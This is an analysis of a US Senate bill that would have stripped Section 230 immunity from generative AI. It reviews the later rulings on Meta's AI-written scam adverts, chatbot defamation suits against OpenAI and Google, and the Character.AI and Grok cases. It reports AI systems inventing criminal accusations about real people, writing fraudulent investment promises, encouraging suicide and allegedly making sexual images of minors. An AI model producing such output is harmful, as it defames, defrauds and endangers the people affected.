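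A defendant would still have to pay for that defence, and the sponsors' reply does not address the cost. A court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The signatories feared that a plaintiff could get past this stage by plausibly alleging that AI was somehow involved, then press for a settlement even if the claim had no merit. The narrower reading of "conduct underlying the claim" would stop some of these cases, but the parties would first have to argue about what the AI did.

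Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* gives the example of someone who sues Google over an automatic summary of other people's web pages. Section 230 lets Google seek an early dismissal. Without it, Google would probably still win by showing that it did not know the summary was false, but perhaps only after discovery or even a trial. Because these legal costs are hardest on start-ups, Cistulli (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, proposed obligations that increase with a company's resources and the risk of its system.

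The meaning of Hawley's phrase "same terms as anybody else" also depends on who AI companies are compared with. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* objected that a service using AI would have less protection than other online services when sued over another person's speech. That is true of the musician's song. But if a chatbot invents a crime, the fairer comparison is with a newspaper that prints its own false story, for which it has no Section 230 immunity.

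R Street made a more ambitious economic argument, crediting Section 230 with much of the growth of the American digital economy, which it said contributed $2.41 trillion, or 10.3 percent of GDP, in 2021. Like Cruz's investment figures, these do not show how much of the growth depended on the immunity. R Street also warned that removing the immunity would hold America back just as China and the United Arab Emirates were releasing powerful models, but the bill would also have applied to foreign companies sued in American courts. R Street made a stronger point when it warned that companies might block lawful but controversial uses of their tools to avoid lawsuits, a concern close to one of Cruz's.

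### A narrower clause

Most of these problems come from the word "involves". Congress could have adopted the courts' test and removed immunity only where generative AI that the service used or provided *contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful*. The table compares the two versions.

| Situation | Could the company use (c)(1) under S. 1993? | Under the narrower clause? |
|---|---|---|
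| A chatbot invents a criminal record | No | No |
| A chatbot repeats a false web page | No | Probably |
| An AI tool sings a user's libellous lyrics | No | Yes |
| An AI system deletes a user's post | No | Yes |
| Someone writes a libel unaided on a network that offers AI tools | Probably | Yes |
| A user manipulates a chatbot into writing a libel | No | Depends on who supplied the falsehood |

The narrower clause would also have covered Hawley's most serious example, the chatbot that asked a man why he had not killed himself sooner, provided the AI generated those words itself.

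Such a clause looks very close to existing law, but it would have made clear that the AI's contribution counts as the company's. A company could then no longer argue that a chatbot's answer comes entirely from other people, through the training data and the user's prompt.

Under narrower wording, courts would still have had to decide how much the AI contributed in each case. If a user asks for an insulting story about a neighbour and the chatbot adds a false accusation of theft, the AI is the source of the accusation. If the user supplies the accusation and the chatbot adds convincing details, the AI's share is less clear. A court might need evidence about the training data and how the model uses it, and the company would hold most of that evidence. The best argument for the broader wording of S. 1993 is that it would have spared plaintiffs this inquiry.

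The narrower clause also would not have dealt with state speech laws, since an AI that explains how to get abortion pills has composed the words the state wants to punish. Congress could have limited the exception to established claims such as defamation and negligence. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* instead favours laws against specific harms, such as deepfakes, while courts work out the broader question.

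Congress had narrowed an earlier Section 230 exception after similar complaints. The 2018 sex-trafficking bill would originally have removed immunity from a much wider range of civil claims. An industry lawyer warned of a "deluge of frivolous litigation", and the Senate rewrote the bill to cover only websites that knowingly facilitate trafficking. Ann Wagner, its original House sponsor, complained that the new version might not help victims. In the Reddit case, the Ninth Circuit agreed that the narrower version could do little of what she had intended. The plaintiffs had contacted Reddit hundreds of times about the images but lost because they had not alleged that Reddit knowingly took part in the trafficking.

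## Whether the bill was needed: later court rulings and later bills

LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists no action on S. 1993 after its referral to committee, and nobody appears to have reintroduced the same text since the bill expired in January 2025. Courts have therefore had to handle generative AI under the existing 1996 law, and their rulings give a fair idea of what the bill would have changed.

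### Does Section 230 cover what a chatbot writes?

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, thought it did not protect chatbots. Cox told the Washington Post in 2023 that if ChatGPT creates something illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Judges may find their view persuasive, but they interpret the text Congress passed in 1996, when it was not thinking about language models.

Jess Miers had compared chatbots with search engines, whose snippets courts already protected. The comparison works well when a chatbot summarises a web page, but badly when it accuses someone of embezzlement that no web page has alleged.

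The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, raised a practical objection to immunity for chatbot operators. Under Section 230, a libel victim can normally still sue the person who wrote the libel. If a chatbot makes up the libel and its operator is immune, the law would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

Miers has since moved much closer to Cox. Now a law professor at the University of Akron, she told Reason that chatbots express "the developers' own editorial framing", so the companies are at least partial creators of what their systems write. She still finds it hard to justify liability when a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them, and she expects AI to need its own kind of immunity eventually. Her new position gives companies a possible defense, because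 the First Amendment may protect a developer's own expression. But a company would struggle to argue in the same case that a chatbot's words are both the company's own speech and information from someone else.

Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley took a middle position in their 2023 paper *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* They placed AI products on a spectrum from search engines that retrieve existing text, which Section 230 is more likely to cover, to systems that create new text. This position fits the statute best, because immunity depends on who provided the particular information at issue. It is also the hardest to apply, because the same chatbot answer can contain an accurate newspaper quotation and an invented criminal conviction.

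S. 1993 would have removed Section 230 immunity in all cases involving generative AI. Reason magazine opposed the bill because it was so broad. It accepted that AI companies may deserve no protection in most cases, but preferred to let courts work out the details.

Courts have been slow to decide whether Section 230 covers generative AI. In February 2026 one of the lawyers suing Google over its chatbot wrote in the Daily Journal that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output. A plaintiff's lawyer has reason to stress this, but a law firm that advises technology companies gave a similar account in August. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) said courts had yet to address the status of products that transform or summarise content.

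### Advertisements written with Meta's AI

The clearest rulings so far concern scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Forrest v. Meta*, a prominent businessman sued Meta after scammers impersonated him to sell fake cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's tools mixed and matched the advertisers' images and text and used generative AI to optimise the result, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*. In June 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts, of the federal trial court for northern California, refused to dismiss the case. The two sides disagreed about how much Meta had shaped the advertisements, and Pitts could not settle that from the complaint.

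Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court went further on 24 March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta*. Scammers had used advertisements to draw people into WhatsApp groups, then persuaded them there to buy nearly worthless shares in a Chinese company. The plaintiffs said the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which rewrites an advertiser's text and alters the images. The plaintiffs counted at least 86 versions of advertisements featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America analyst.

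Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied all the unlawful content. Seeborg answered by citing a Reuters journalist's experiment, in a passage of the order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces. The journalist asked Meta's tool for an advertisement about making 10 percent a week. Some versions repeated that offer, but others added a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg wrote that the scammers may have provided the inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

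This reasoning applies the material contribution test to generative AI. The advertisements were unlawful because they contained false statements, and Meta's system allegedly wrote some of them. Seeborg ruled only that the allegations, if true, would defeat the immunity, so Meta could still have tried to disprove them later. Under S. 1993, Meta would have lost the defence at once because its own generative tool was part of the conduct at issue.

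On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a very similar case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026). The plaintiffs were financial advisers whose names and faces scammers had used in advertisements without permission. They argued that Meta had "developed" the advertisements by using its targeting systems to show them to more people, but did not allege that Meta had helped to make them. Seeborg held that the targeting only helped the scammers to spread their own content, and he gave the advisers 21 days to amend their complaint.

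Whether S. 1993 would have helped the advisers is less clear. They alleged that Meta used machine-learning systems to deliver the advertisements, but a system that predicts who will click may not be able to generate content. If Meta's system could not, the bill would not have affected its immunity. If Meta had built its targeting on a language model, the bill could have removed that immunity even though the model had written nothing.

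Meta moved to dismiss *Bouck* again, and Seeborg granted the motion on 11 June. A 1998 federal law prevents plaintiffs from bringing certain securities fraud class actions under state law. The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the false statements, but that argument brought their case under the 1998 law, because the case now concerned Meta's own false statements in connection with a sale of shares. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, calls this a "switcheroo", in which plaintiffs get past Section 230 and then lose on other grounds. In July another judge of the same court held that the 1998 law also barred the claims in two similar cases.

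S. 1993 would not have changed the outcome of any of these class actions, because it would have left the 1998 law untouched. Under the bill, the *Bouck* investors would not have had to argue over who wrote the advertisements, but they would still have lost.

The March ruling may still help other plaintiffs prove fault. Meta said it had not known what was in the advertisements because software reviewed them. Seeborg thought the advertisements were so obviously fraudulent that a jury could infer that Meta knew. He wrote that Meta could not claim ignorance because it had "tasked some software program with doing the first pass". Goldman found this reasoning superficial because Seeborg never explained when a company knows what its software has processed. That question matters in nearly every AI case, and S. 1993 did not address it.

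### A ruling the bill would have reversed

*Ryan v. X Corp.* is the case that S. 1993 would have changed most clearly. On 9 December 2024, the northern California court held that a service does not lose Section 230 immunity by using generative AI to moderate content. Crowell & Moring reports that the court found no authority for the contrary view.

S. 1993 would have provided that authority. X would have lost its (c)(1) defence and had to rely on its good faith under (c)(2)(A), as the coalition letter had predicted.

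### Chatbots in court

Section 230 has hardly mattered in lawsuits over chatbot output. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated text for a journalist stating that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia state court gave OpenAI summary judgment, a win without a trial after both sides have gathered evidence. The court relied on ordinary defamation law. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the court held that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce such errors showed the company had not been negligent.

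Walters would have lost under S. 1993 too. His case illustrates the sponsors' point that plaintiffs would still have to prove their claims. It also shows the expense to a company of defending against such claims, since OpenAI won only after discovery and expert testimony.

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, has got further with his lawsuit against Google. He lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made about him between August and October 2025, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. Google does not argue that any of them is true. It asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that anyone else saw the statements, that Google was at fault, or that he had suffered damage. Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July.

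The opinion does not mention Section 230. Google has used it successfully to defend search results, so its absence here suggests that the company doubted the defense would succeed, though defendants can have other reasons for leaving an argument out. In *Can AI Libel You?*, law professors Volokh and Bambauer discuss the case and treat it as settled that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

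Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. His best evidence is that he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the answer about him was likely to be false.

Some of Starbuck's other allegations are much weaker. He cites Google's AI output as evidence that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users and has a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. These statements may be fabricated, as the criminal records allegedly were. Adams let both allegations stand because Delaware requires only that a claim be possible at this stage. The ruling therefore gives some support to the bill's critics, who feared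 that without immunity, plaintiffs could reach expensive discovery on weak allegations. But these allegations survived without S. 1993, and a federal court would have required more.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is closest to the cases that Hawley cared about most. A mother sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her teenage son killed himself. On 21 May 2025, a federal court in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including wrongful death and a breach of Florida's consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). In December 2023, Hawley had told the Senate that a parent in this position could do nothing in court.

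Accounts conflict on whether the company raised Section 230. Semafor reported that the company's lawyers raised it along with the First Amendment, and that the judge did not directly address Section 230. Others have reported that the company never invoked it. Either way, the claims were about the app's design and the risks its makers should have foreseen, not about publishing harmful content. Quinn Emanuel sees the same pattern across the early chatbot cases and expects design claims to be a greater danger to AI companies than claims about publishing.

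S. 1993 would not have changed any of these three outcomes, but it would have stopped later defendants from claiming Section 230 immunity. Trial court rulings like these do not bind other judges, and a ruling that never mentions Section 230 does not settle what the law means.

### Waiting for the appeals courts

No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers generative AI output. The closest decisions concern platforms' recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok had no immunity for recommending a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, because the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. If choosing somebody else's video counts as the company's own expression, writing an original answer almost certainly does too. But other courts have rejected that reasoning, and in 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for Meta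 in a case about its algorithms.

A procedural ruling may lengthen the wait. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to apply Section 230 in litigation over social media addiction. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court treated Section 230 as a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. A company that loses the argument early will usually have to finish the case in the trial court before it can appeal.

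Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects that the ruling makes early dismissal harder for services of every size. The ruling gives people suing AI companies in the western states part of what S. 1993 promised, because a company can no longer delay a case with an early appeal over Section 230 immunity. However, it does not help plaintiffs if the judge accepts the Section 230 defence.

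Several pending cases could clarify whether Section 230 covers generative AI. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that lawsuits filed in several California counties over OpenAI's GPT-4o model are now before one court in San Francisco. OpenAI could raise Section 230 as a defense there, although Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the company was not claiming its protection.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a better reason to try. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, describes a case brought by three Tennessee teenagers who say that its Grok chatbot turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Four other people have brought a proposed class action over sexualised images, which xAI wants to move from California to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

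In cases like these, a user supplies the photograph and asks for the illegal image, so xAI could argue that the user is the real creator. The reasoning in *Bouck* weighs against this, because Grok allegedly produced the feature that makes the image unlawful. S. 1993 would have ruled out the argument, and its bluntness would have been an advantage here.

### What Congress tried next

Hawley's later bills would create a legal ground for suing, which S. 1993 did not. In 2025, he and Blumenthal proposed the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Hawley's office said would let people sue companies that train AI on their creative work or personal data without permission.

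That September, Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim for harm caused by defective ones. The bill is much closer than S. 1993 to what Hawley described at the May 2023 hearing. It would also make Section 230 less important, because a claim that a product is badly designed does not necessarily treat its maker as a publisher. The Ninth Circuit allowed such a claim against Snap in 2021.

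The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, focuses on children instead of taking the general approach of S. 1993. As introduced, it would require chatbot companies to check users' ages, ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that encourage suicide or sexual conduct. Section 230 is not a defence to a federal prosecution, so Congress would not need to amend it for the criminal provisions to work. The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, a stage S. 1993 never reached.

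Cruz's 2026 bill on parental control of chatbots is narrower still. It fits his 2023 demand for something "targeted", but it relies on parents to prevent harm, whereas Hawley wanted them to be able to sue afterwards. None of these bills appears to have become law.

At Cruz's Commerce Committee hearing on 18 March 2026, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged Congress to make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI output. His proposal keeps S. 1993's coverage of chatbots but drops its coverage of AI moderation, because deleting a post produces no output for anyone to sue over. It could still remove immunity for an accurate AI translation of a user's libel, unless Congress also required the AI to have contributed to what was unlawful.

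Six days later, Judge Seeborg reached much the same conclusion about Meta's advertisements without new legislation. Carson's proposal would still be useful because other judges are free to disagree with Seeborg.

Congress may instead create a new protection for AI companies. The White House has proposed a national AI framework that would override many state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* highlights one of the framework's recommendations, that developers should not be held responsible under state law when other people put their models to "unlawful use". Carson (2025), in *A New Section 230*, had attacked an earlier plan to override state AI laws as a second version of the 1996 immunity.

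The White House's recommendation could matter more than Section 230. The scammers in *Bouck* were third parties using Meta's AI unlawfully, and the people who allegedly asked Grok for sexual images of teenagers were third parties using xAI's. A law that followed the recommendation's wording could give both companies a defence to state claims, even if every court agreed that Section 230 gives them none.
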